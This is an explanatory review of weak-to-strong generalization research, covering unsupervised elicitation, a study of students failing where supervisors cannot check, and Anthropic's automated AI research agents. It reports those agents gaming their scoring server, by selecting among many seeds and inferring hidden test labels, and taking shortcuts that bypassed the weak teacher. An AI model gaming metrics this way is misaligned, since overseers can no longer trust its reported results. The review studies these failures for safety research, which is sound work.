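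*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that human beliefs can be more prominent than truth. The paper tests methods that try to draw out what a model knows using no labels, or labels only for an easier task. In one test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a math problem. The methods became less accurate when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, picked at random. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning instead. These methods don't train on weak labels for the task itself, so the results are only indirect evidence about weak-to-strong training.

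One good reply to the worry about imitation is that a student can repeat its supervisor's mistakes in its answers and still represent the correct answers internally. On a set of language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train linear classifiers on the strong model's internal activations. These classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on the pretrained model and 78% after the model was finetuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for finetuning the whole model on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's activations, though extracting them still required correct labels.

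The other reply is that people also make slips and disagree with each other, and these errors look more like random noise. A student can filter out noise, as the mixed experiment showed. The most important factor is then how many errors people have in common. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* acknowledges that its methods for handling unreliable labels may not cope with the subjectivity and bias of human annotators.

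### Knowledge the student has already seen

Pretraining leakage, as Burns and colleagues use the term, includes test questions that appear in the training text. It also includes indirect exposure, such as similar questions on an online forum or the same task in a slightly different form.

Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles something the model expects to see. If so, the good results from prompting with five weakly labeled examples are a poorer guide to the future than the finetuning results.

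The ImageNet experiment answers a narrow version of the objection. Pretraining had included no category labels, so the result shows that a student trained on weak labels can use knowledge that nobody demonstrated to it.

However, a linear classifier on top of the frozen DINO network was enough to do this, so the network must already have separated the categories fairly well. This is unsurprising because objects such as dogs and trucks look different. Nobody knows whether language models represent hidden flaws in programs, or the honesty of statements, as distinctly. People can also do the ImageNet task well, so the experiment doesn't test superhuman knowledge.

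*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method that uses no outside labels. ICM searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model can easily predict from one another and that don't contradict each other, then finetunes the model on them. It worked as well as training on correct labels for judging math solutions and spotting common misconceptions. But it did no better than guessing when the desired concept didn't stand out. In that test, the researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun and told the model only to pick the better poem.

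No method could have passed that test without labels, because the model had no way to learn about the preference. Weak labels would have given it some information. But a student that must learn a concept from its supervisor, rather than recognize one it already knows, is more vulnerable to the supervisor's mistakes.

### People as weak supervisors

The obvious way to test the analogy is with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggested having third graders supervise the strongest available models and checking whether the results resemble those from weak model supervisors. Few researchers have tried anything like this, partly because human labels are slow and expensive to collect.

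Wen and colleagues came fairly close to testing humans as supervisors of a stronger AI, using a task on which language models are much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time on a sample of test pairs. The model was right about 80% of the time with correct labels, and about as often with ICM. It didn't show its full ability when prompted with examples that people had labeled.

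Weak human supervision did fall short here, but there was very little of it. The prompt drew on only 48 labeled pairs, and the labels were 53.8% accurate, so about 26 were right and 22 wrong. An experiment with thousands of human labels would be more informative. Leakage is also possible, since many bloggers give their sex online.

A larger comparison used Alpaca, a dataset of paired responses to user requests. One person labeled each training pair, and a majority vote of four people decided the test answers. A model finetuned on the single-person labels agreed with the majority 65.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a model finetuned on ICM labels. This advantage is small, and the comparison doesn't show whether the student beat its human teachers, which would require knowing the single annotators' accuracy on the test pairs.

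Wen and colleagues also compared ICM labels with randomly flipped labels of the same accuracy, and the model did substantially better with the ICM labels. Random errors did little harm in the 2023 paper, probably because its students had 13,000 examples over which to average out the noise, whereas this test used only as many as fit into a prompt, such as 160 for Alpaca. ICM's mistakes are also ones the model would tend to make anyway, so they may have little effect on its performance.

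In their most practical test, Wen and colleagues trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using a reward model trained on ICM labels and the other using a reward model trained on high-quality human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models graded the assistants, so the scores can't reveal errors that it shares with them.

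### Mistakes where the teacher can't see them

A capable student might also behave well on questions its supervisor can check and badly on the others. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, claim to have found a form of this, which they call weak-to-strong deception. (The lead author is Wenkai Yang, not the Yuqing Yang of *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*.)

The experiments used a weak model to teach a strong one to prefer harmless responses, while a second training signal favored a different goal. In the explicit version, training further reinforced the harmful response whenever the student already favored it. In the implicit version, the student also trained on 4,000 correctly labeled comparisons about helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. Most of the models came from the GPT-2 and OPT families, and some tests used Mistral-7B or Llama 3 models with up to 70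 billion parameters.

The conflicting signal caused the student to get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues measured how many of these lost answers were ones that the strong model knew and the weak model didn't. They counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave that answer a probability of at least 75%. The deception score is then

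deception score = lost answers that only the strong model knew ÷ all lost answers

If the student lost 100 answers and the strong model alone knew 30 of them, the score would be 0.3.

On reward modeling, the scores were all around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. They rose with the student's capability and fell with the teacher's. The pattern was the same when the student received only the teacher's choice of response, without its confidence in that choice.

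"Deception" is the wrong word for this. To deceive someone is to try to give them a false belief, and the score doesn't measure whether the student represents what its teacher knows. Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as a sign of deception, but some lost answers would fall in this region even if the losses were random.

There is also a simpler reason to expect them there. If a teacher is unsure or wrong about a question, its labels give the right answer little support, so a second training signal can easily change the student's answer. The paper's example fits this explanation. Asked about ways to steal electricity, the weak teacher gave the harmless response a probability of 43%, and the strong model trained on correct labels gave it 99%. Without the conflicting signal, the student only slightly favored the harmless response, at 53%. With the signal, that probability fell to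 30%.

Yang and colleagues consider a related explanation, that a stronger student simply knows more that its teacher doesn't. They reply that, with GPT-2-XL as the teacher, the deception score grew faster than this region of knowledge. But the score could grow faster without any change in the student's motives. Suppose the teacher is unsure about 40% of all questions, and 80% of lost answers are always among them. If the student knows a quarter of the answers in that group, the region covers 10% of all questions and the score is about 0.2. If a better student knows three quarters of them, the region grows by 20 percentage points, to 30%, while the score grows by about 0.4, to 0.6.

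They also tried training the student only on labels that were correct and that the teacher was confident about. This didn't lower the scores, which they take as a sign of some deeper mechanism. But a student trained this way gets no practice on the questions its teacher finds hard, so it should still be most likely to lose the answers to those questions. Putting a model of intermediate ability between teacher and student lowered the scores somewhat and improved accuracy. All of these results come from single training runs.

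The finding is still worrying even if it is described more modestly. When goals conflict, much of the damage can occur where the supervisor is least able to notice it, and that share grows with the gap in ability. A test of real strategic behavior would need a student with a goal of its own and a reason to hide it. The 2023 plan doesn't address this problem, because Burns and colleagues assume that pretrained models won't have long-term goals or be deceptive.

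### Unfamiliar data

In the 2023 experiments, the weak supervisor labeled the same kind of data it had trained on. People supervising advanced AI would often face unfamiliar material, which they might misjudge. Jeon and colleagues imitated this by training the supervisor on one kind of data and having it label another. They then trained and tested the student on the second kind.

They first trained AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet pictures and had it label pictures corrupted in 19 different ways. On 11 of the 19 corruptions, the student did worse than its teacher. They then used three datasets with natural shifts: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue images from new hospitals, and satellite images from later years. Naive students averaged 46.8% accuracy, barely above the teachers' 45.6%, although the ceilings averaged about 84%.

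Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each one's predictions. The student first trains on examples where all the teachers agree. Training then alternates between adjusting the student and adjusting the weight given to each teacher. Without the first stage, an untrained student could give all the weight to whichever teacher happened to agree with its first guesses. RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, even though it had no correct labels.

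The table gives PGR in percent and lists three teachers for RAVEN. In the medical tests, the teacher trained on Indian exam questions, then labeled American exam questions.

| Data and student | Naive | Confidence loss | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three image collections, DINO ViT-B/8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 16.1 |
| Amazon reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9 | 0.5 | 74.6 |
| Amazon reviews, Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4 | 17.6 | 85.9 |
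| Amazon reviews, Qwen2.5-14B | 49.7 | 48.0 | 53.6 |
| Medical exams, Meditron-7B | 17.9 | 30.5 | 42.6 |
| Medical exams, Meditron-70B | 17.5 | 17.2 | 19.0 |

The failure is much clearer for images than for text, where every naive student beat its teacher. The highest PGR figures also come from small gaps. Llama's 74.6%, for example, is a gain of 3 accuracy points out of a possible 4. On the image collections, RAVEN recovered less than 20% of the gap, and using more teachers raised its PGR only to 19%.

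The three teachers in these tests differed only in their random starting values, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture the variety of human annotators. When they used teachers with different designs, or trained each one on data from different cameras, hospitals or years, RAVEN's PGR on images was only about 10%. RAVEN still beat the other methods, but this lower figure is probably more realistic.

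*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examined a narrower kind of change. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but isn't part of the task. If most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, a model may learn to judge the animal by the background. The model then does badly on the minority group, which consists of cows in deserts and camels in pastures.

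Liu and colleagues asked what happens when the minority group makes up a share a of the teacher's training data, b of the student's and t of the test data. They analyzed linear models with a very large supply of weak labels. If teacher and student represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the errors are proportional to

teacher: p + m(t − a)²

student: 1 + m(b − a)²

Here p (at least 2) measures how complicated the teacher's representation of the background is, and m measures how sharply the two groups differ. The student ignores individual backgrounds and in effect treats every picture as having the average background of its training set. The teacher's predictions are most reliable at the average background of its own training data, so the student does best when the two averages match.

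With p = 2, m = 20, a = 0.4 and t = 0.5, the teacher's error is 2.2. The student's error is 1 if its data have the same minority share as the teacher's. If the minority share is only 0.1, the student's error is 2.8, which is worse than the teacher's, and more weak labels won't help.

Tests on four image datasets, including one of birds on misleading backgrounds, showed the same pattern. Students improved as their own data became more balanced if the teacher had trained on balanced data, but if the teacher had trained on heavily skewed data, they gained more from equally skewed data than from balanced data. A supervisor who balances the student's data without knowing that the teacher's data were skewed could therefore make the student worse.

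The proposed fix trains the student in the usual way, then retrains it on the examples it is most confident about. The retraining uses generalized cross-entropy, a loss designed for noisy labels, which Burns and colleagues had tried on language tasks without success. If the student gives the weak label probability p, the loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where q is between 0 and 1. Larger values of q reduce the penalty for confidently rejecting a label.

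This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models and data, with relative gains of about 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. When the teacher's data were skewed and the student's were balanced, part of the benefit came from dropping minority examples, which made the student's data more like the teacher's. Accuracy on the worst-off group still rose on average. These gains are measured against ordinary weak-to-strong training, so they don't by themselves show that the student beat its teacher.

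### Checking whether it worked

Researchers could detect all of the failures described so far because they had the correct answers. EleutherAI argues that this dependence on correct answers is the central problem with relying on weak-to-strong generalization. Results vary between datasets, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Someone must confirm that the student generalized as intended, which requires a signal more reliable than the supervision it trained on. Humans supervising a stronger AI, the case the experiments are meant to represent, don't have such a signal.

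Checking a student model takes far fewer correct labels than training it. A team of experts who spent weeks on each question, perhaps with help from other AI systems, might produce a few hundred trustworthy answers, enough to estimate the student's accuracy on similar questions. This wouldn't help with questions that experts couldn't settle however long they spent.

Supervisors could instead test the student on easier questions that they can check, but a chess experiment by Burns and colleagues shows that improvement on those may not carry over to harder ones. They finetuned models with correct labels on puzzles that people find easy, then tested them on puzzles of all levels. Finetuning improved the models' overall performance, often even on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on. But on the hardest puzzles, those rated 2000 or above, the models did about the same as before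 or slightly worse.

Correct answers can also enter an experiment in less obvious ways. Canavan and colleagues designed their study to imitate a supervisor without labels, but they used correct answers to choose which layer of the model to read and, for some methods, to decide which of two opposite outputs meant "true". They disclose this, and it's a normal way to compare methods fairly. A real supervisor would have to make these choices without correct answers and would probably get worse results.

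Burns and colleagues hope to find signs of good generalization that need no labels, such as consistent answers to related questions. Checking consistency can expose some failures, since a model that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. But a model can also be perfectly consistent if it reports what people believe, or sorts statements by political leaning, instead of judging what is true.

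## AI agents doing weak-to-strong research at Anthropic

Raising PGR usually takes a researcher who thinks of a method, writes the code, waits for the training run and then tries something else. In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents do this work, and Wen and colleagues published the experiment that April in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a task where two of the researchers had reached 0.23 by tuning earlier methods by hand. Two of the paper's five authors, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had also worked on OpenAI's 2023 paper.

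### A problem with a single score

Weak-to-strong training is unusually easy to hand over to agents because success is measured by one number. The experimenters have the correct labels, so a program can calculate a student's PGR without anyone reading the agent's work. Wen and colleagues call problems that can be scored this way "outcome-gradable". Each training run took less than two hours, so an agent could test an idea, see the score and try again many times in a few days. Most alignment problems aren't outcome-gradable. For instance, no program can score how much we can learn about a large model from an experiment on a much smaller one.

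Anthropic also had a longer-term reason for choosing this problem. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, suggests that a weak-to-strong method that worked across many domains could help train agents to judge research that has no objective score.

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters. Wen and colleagues built three tasks, each with two possible answers: which of two chat responses is better, whether a math solution is correct, and whether a program is correct. Each task had an ordinary test set and a second one with less familiar material. The second set used different benchmarks for chat, AIME competition problems for math, and harder problems than those in training for programming.

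Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They started with working versions of the earlier methods, posted findings to a shared forum, and uploaded code to shared storage. Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the sandboxes. To score an idea, an agent sent its student's predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. Agents could make unlimited submissions.

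The agents developed their methods only on the chat task. Wen and colleagues kept math and programming for later tests, because agents had found ways to solve both without using the weak labels or the student's own abilities.

Each agent also started with a short, vague research direction. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, quotes one in the newsletter *Import AI 454*, which was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. Another was to use tools for examining a model's internals. Nine agents without these directions soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as self-training, and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. During development, the researchers also tried making agents follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning and coding, which made results worse. Agents without a fixed sequence tended to test an idea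 with a small experiment before starting a full training run.

### How fair was the comparison with humans?

The two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers: training on the weak labels, training only on the labels the teacher was confident about, eliciting the student's knowledge without labels, and using reinforcement learning to train the student to write critiques that help the teacher. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five further days, working a combined 800 hours, or about 89 hours each. The total cost was roughly $18,000.

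This comparison favors the agents. The researchers tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and already had the researchers' code. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call it "a bounded human comparison" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), their own test of research agents. Nobody knows what two researchers would have achieved with 800 hours and a free choice of methods, though they would have cost far more than the agents' $22 an hour.

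Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The 0.97 method isn't one of them.

| Method | What it does | PGR on chat |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and evolution strategy | Finds a consistent direction in the student's activations, then rewards consistent and confident answers | 0.93 |
| Posterior label model | Estimates how likely each weak label is to be right | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Trains on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's internal features | 0.75 |
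| Two-phase curriculum | Trains on the teacher's most confident labels, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels from which the student learns least | 0.62 |

The curriculum's score makes the human baseline look rather low. The researchers had tuned two methods, training on all the labels and training only on the confident ones, and neither scored above 0.23. An agent used the two in succession, with smaller training steps in the second phase, and scored 0.68. The order may matter that much, but some of the difference may come from better tuning or from choosing among many attempts by their test scores.

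### The probe and the evolution strategy

The 0.93 method builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS), which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced. CCS turns each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and records the model's internal activity on both. It then trains a probe to give each statement a probability of being true, using no correct labels. If the two probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, the loss is

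(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The loss is low when the two statements' probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. Two probabilities of 0.5 also add up to 1, but neither is close to 0, so the loss is 0.25. Two probabilities of 0.9 meet neither condition and give a loss of 1.45.

The agent combined CCS with an evolution strategy, which changes a model's parameters at random, scores the results, and moves toward the changes that scored well. Ordinary training instead calculates which way to adjust each parameter. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used an evolution strategy to finetune all the parameters of billion-parameter language models, which researchers had widely believed wouldn't work. The agent's version adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

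The full method has five steps.

1. Train a CCS probe on each layer of the strong model and keep the one with the lowest loss. The probe separates the two answers but doesn't know which is the right one, so choose the reading that agrees with the majority of the weak labels.
2. Resample the training data so that examples on which probe and teacher agree appear more often. Examples on which they disagree get very little weight, since one of the two must be wrong.
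3. Finetune the student on the weak labels for one pass, showing each pair of responses in both orders.
4. Refine the student with the evolution strategy, scoring each random change on 200 unlabeled training examples.
5. Repeat all of this with 16 random seeds and average the predictions, leaving out the most extreme 15% at each end.

The score in step 4 is the average of

(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) · |2p − 1|

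where p is the student's probability that the response shown first is better, and p′ is the same probability after the two responses swap places. A student that gives 0.9 and then 0.1 prefers the same response both times and scores 0.8. One that gives 0.9 both times merely likes whatever comes first, and scores 0.16.

This score is computed without the correct answers, so a student that always and confidently preferred the longer response would score very well. The method relies on the weak labels and the probe to first steer the student toward the right criterion. The evolution strategy then makes the student apply that criterion more firmly.

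Unsupervised methods like CCS are known to sometimes pick up the wrong feature, such as a speaker's political leaning. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the blog post on their study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that such methods also did poorly at spotting malicious computer commands, partly because answer length was a prominent feature. They also warn that standard preference datasets are likely to make these methods look better than they are. The agents' chat task used this kind of data.

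### Estimating which labels are wrong

The 0.78 method treats each weak label as evidence and calculates how much weight to give it. First, before any finetuning, the strong model compares the two responses under several prompts and in both orders, which gives a prior probability π that response A is better.

Next it estimates two rates for each example. One, t, is the chance that the teacher picks A if A really is better. The other, f, is the chance that it picks A if A is worse. Both depend on clues such as the teacher's confidence and how much the strong model's answers vary between prompts. If the teacher picked A, Bayes' rule gives

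P(A is better) = πt ÷ (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the strong model gives A a 30% chance and the teacher chooses A, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.4. A's probability in the new label is then 46%, so the label still slightly favors B. With a more reliable teacher, at t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, A's probability would be 79%. If t and f are equal, the teacher's choice carries no information and the probability stays at 30%.

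The student trains on these probabilities. Its predictions then replace the original model's answers, and the method estimates the rates again, for two rounds in all. This is the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which statisticians have used since the 1970s to estimate how often raters are wrong when the right answers are unknown. Like the confidence loss, the method weighs the student's prediction against the weak label, but here the weighting varies by example.

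Both methods combine known parts inventively, and Wen and colleagues say that checking the agents' solutions took far less time than devising them would have.

### New tasks and a larger model

The agents' search relied on correct labels, which the server used to calculate PGR. A method found this way is therefore useful for supervising very capable AI only if it still works on tasks it wasn't developed for.

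Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on math and code, allowing changes only to their settings. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, where the human baseline was about half as high. The other method reached 0.75 on math but hurt performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgments from before finetuning, which were much worse for code than for math.

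The 0.94 on math is better evidence than the 0.97 on chat, because the agents hadn't developed the method on math problems. But both tests used the same two Qwen models as teacher and student, so the math result doesn't show that the method works with other models.

The researchers then tried the posterior label model with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, on data about which chat responses are more helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the base model, which had only weak preferences when it had to choose A or B in a single token. This puts π close to 0.5, so the formula favors the teacher's label whenever t is larger than f. The method can make that label less certain but has little basis for reversing it. The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit what the model knew, and that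 letting it reason before choosing might have worked better.

Anthropic's summary says that this test used the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. The research post says instead that the test used the label model, which scored 0.78 on chat, and the post's explanation of the failure only makes sense for a method that uses the base model's preferences. The post is therefore probably right, in which case the best method's performance on a production model is unknown. The Decoder's headline, that the results "vanished in production", overstates the result of one trial of one method.

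### Raising the score without solving the problem

Some agents found shortcuts in the data. On math, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the teacher. On programming, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be right, and they also wrote tests and ran the programs. Running a program is a sensible way to check it in practice, but it makes the weak teacher unnecessary, so a high PGR obtained this way doesn't measure how well weak supervision works.

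Other tricks exploited the scoring server. In an extreme case, an agent trained students with many random seeds, picked the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation of students, and repeated this. Agents also inferred the correct test labels for the five examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score went up or down.

Scores on a held-out test set are unbiased only if nobody uses them to choose the method. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and an agent submits 100 students, each with a true accuracy of 75%. Their scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the students' errors were independent, the highest score would be about 3.4 points too high on average. If the teacher and the ceiling were 20 points apart, this would add 0.17 to the PGR even though no student was better than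 the others.

The effect would be smaller with real students because they share many errors. The probe method also averages 16 seeds, which leaves less random variation to select from. Such selection is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, especially given the math result, but it probably makes 0.97 somewhat too high. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was essentially a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods.

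Limiting the number of submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks. Testing on less familiar data didn't expose the shortcuts in math and programming, because they worked on that data too.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries. But none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment, so there may be others that nobody noticed.

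This is why Wen and colleagues see designing evaluations as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Agents can try out ideas for $22 an hour, so good ideas are less scarce than evaluations whose scores rise only when a method improves. The researchers recommend giving agents several datasets and domains during the search, then testing the resulting methods on new ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner later had agents optimize several safety benchmarks at once.

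### Reactions and related tests

Anthropic released the code and datasets, but no outside group appears to have published a rerun by December 2026. The available outside evidence is about research agents in general.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave agents 25 tasks from scientific machine learning, with eight high-end processors and 12 hours per task. The agents improved real benchmarks without human help, mostly through engineering rather than scientific reasoning. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) likewise found that agents produce competitive solutions only some of the time and that real innovation is rare. Both findings are consistent with the Anthropic study, where the winning methods recombined older ideas and depended on many rounds of scoring.

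People in Anthropic's experiment proposed research directions, chose the problem, built the datasets and caught the cheating. Clark understates their contribution by arguing that machines would take over people's only meaningful role if they could propose good research directions. Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to the whole research process. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference submissions, six days, and $3,000 of model access for each question. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the results.

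The agents did all the engineering, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half the budget. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats and continued. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. This is a small test with reviewers who knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models. But it suggests that the agents' success at Anthropic depended heavily on having a score to guide them.

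The most direct criticism comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research consists of judgments that people systematically get wrong, such as how far the results of an honesty test on one model apply to a more capable one. Agents trained on human approval would learn to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. In the Anthropic study, people chose PGR as the metric and agents optimized it. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to design such metrics themselves, and a flaw in one would then affect all the work that relied on it.

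They also warn about adding up evidence from many papers. If ten papers each find a new model safe, but the agents that wrote them share a false assumption, all ten can be wrong. Later experiments would expose such an error in most sciences, but in alignment, developers might learn of it only after they had deployed a dangerous system.

The gaming at Anthropic supports part of this argument, since agents exploited flaws that the researchers hadn't foreseen in a metric they understood well. But the researchers recognized each trick once they saw it, because they had the correct labels and could follow the code. Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that reviewers would examine and accept, and an experiment that a program can score doesn't test for those.

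## What came before the 2023 paper and what later papers kept

OpenAI based its 2023 experiment mostly on existing ideas. Alignment researchers had already proposed having less capable supervisors oversee a more capable model, and other machine-learning researchers had trained student models that outperformed their teachers. Burns and colleagues cite both kinds of work, but their experiment differed from each.

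### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching. It uses a model whose ability at a task falls between that of most people and that of experts. Non-experts try to get the model to do the task well without asking experts or reading anything experts have written. Experts judge the result only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable advice from a language model trained on medical research and a great deal of bad advice. These non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that experts can still find their mistakes.

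*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of the proposal, in a simplified version run at Anthropic. Some participants answered difficult exam questions. Others had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it. Both groups could consult a chat model that often made mistakes. With its help, people scored about 10 points higher than the model did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

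This was a small test. Each task had 100 questions and five participants, and the researchers excluded one person per task who did very well without help. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% and the others 57%. The exclusion makes sense because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but it left only four people per task.

In this experiment, people talked to the model without training it and then chose an answer themselves, so the result measures how a person and a model perform together. In the 2023 experiment, the supervisor only supplied labels, and the student then answered alone.

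Bowman and colleagues also scored answers against an existing answer key. In the full sandwiching design, researchers compare a model aligned by non-experts to one aligned under careful expert supervision. The expert-supervised model plays almost the same role as OpenAI's strong ceiling, so the idea of a ceiling came before the 2023 paper. But Burns and colleagues trained a ceiling for the models they tested and used it to score every student.

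### Replacing the people with a smaller model

The closest precursor is artificial sandwiching, a variant Samuel Bowman suggested in 2022 in which a weaker language model takes the place of the non-expert. A model can go through in hours a procedure that can take weeks to set up with people. In one suggested experiment, a small model judges a debate between two larger ones. In another, a model that can read only short texts questions a model that has read a long one.

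In both of these, the weak model interacts with the strong one to make use of its answers, whereas OpenAI's weak supervisor never interacts with the student. Later experiments in which small models judged debates between larger ones are therefore closer to artificial sandwiching than to the 2023 paper.

Bowman also warned that if the two models differ only in ability, the weak model's best strategy is to let the strong one do the whole task, and researchers learn nothing about supervision. OpenAI's design avoids this because the student is a base model that has to learn what the task is from the weak labels. But in both designs, the strong model has no incentive to mislead its supervisor unless the experimenters add one, as they do when they assign a debater the wrong answer to defend.

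### Students that outperformed their teachers

Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong training as a special type of weakly supervised learning, in which models train on unreliable labels. Much of the large earlier literature on noisy labels deals with simpler errors, spread evenly over the examples. The 2023 experiment also varies the ability of both the labeler and the learner, which researchers have little reason to do if they only want a good classifier from bad labels.

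Work on knowledge distillation is more similar to the 2023 paper. Distillation usually trains a small student model to match a large teacher, so that the student takes less compute to run. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues instead gave the student the same design and size as its teacher. The students consistently made fewer errors than their teachers on image classification.

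But these students also had the correct labels, and trained to predict them while matching the teacher's probabilities. Furlanello and colleagues show that part of the teacher's effect resembles weighting the correct labels. If the teacher gives the right category a probability of 90% for one photograph and 30% for another, the first label counts about three times as much. This weighting can help even a student that ends up more accurate than the teacher.

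*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019) describes experiments with much worse teachers. Some were smaller than their students, and others were badly trained networks that might get only 10% of the images right. According to *Dynamic Rectification Knowledge Distillation* (2022), students taught by either kind could do better than they would have without a teacher. PGR instead measures a student's improvement over its teacher, which would prove very little when the teacher is right only 10% of the time.

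Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, came closest to training a strong student with a weaker teacher. They trained a network, EfficientNet-B7, on ImageNet's correct labels and had it label 300 million other images. After filtering these images, they trained the larger EfficientNet-L2 on both the correct labels and the teacher's. They then used the student as the next teacher and repeated the process.

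They also made the student's task harder than the teacher's. The teacher labeled clean images, while the student had to predict the same labels from distorted versions, with parts of its network randomly switched off. This forces the student to give the same answer to different versions of a picture. Later work used a similar idea, consistency across paraphrases, to explain how a student can correct its teacher.

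The final student reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with 85.0% for EfficientNet-B7 and 85.5% for EfficientNet-L2 trained only on the correct labels. If we treat B7 as the weak model and L2 as the ceiling, the PGR is (88.4 − 85.0) ÷ (85.5 − 85.0), or 680%. This figure is not meaningful, because the student trained on everything the ceiling model did, plus a huge number of extra images. PGR is useful only when the student gets no correct labels and the ceiling model gets a comparable amount of data.

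| Design | Supervisor | What the stronger model learns from | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching, as proposed | People without expertise | Whatever those people can provide | The model under expert supervision |
| Bowman and colleagues | People without expertise | Nothing, since people only talk to it | The people alone and the model alone |
| Artificial sandwiching | A weaker model | Left open | Known answers |
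| Furlanello and colleagues | A network of the same size | Correct labels and the teacher's predictions | The teacher |
| Xie and colleagues | A network of equal or smaller size | Correct labels and the teacher's labels for other images | Earlier image models |
| Burns and colleagues | A much smaller model | The teacher's labels alone | The same model trained on correct labels |

Burns and colleagues note that the students in these teacher-student experiments, unlike their own, started from random parameters and had access to correct labels. The gap in ability was also much larger in the 2023 work, and they compare it to the gap between a supervisor at a third-grade level and a student at a twelfth-grade level.

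The 2023 paper was new in finetuning a pretrained model on weak labels alone, measuring that model's ceiling, and reducing the comparison to one ratio. It also repeated the experiment across seven orders of magnitude of compute and several kinds of task. Researchers had already long used the same kind of ratio to place game-playing programs on a scale from random play to human play.

### What the follow-ups reused

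Yao and colleagues' 2026 paper on pretraining cites about 30 earlier works on weak-to-strong generalization, about half of them under theory. This gives a rough lower limit on the number of follow-ups, since the list leaves out several papers that reused the setup.

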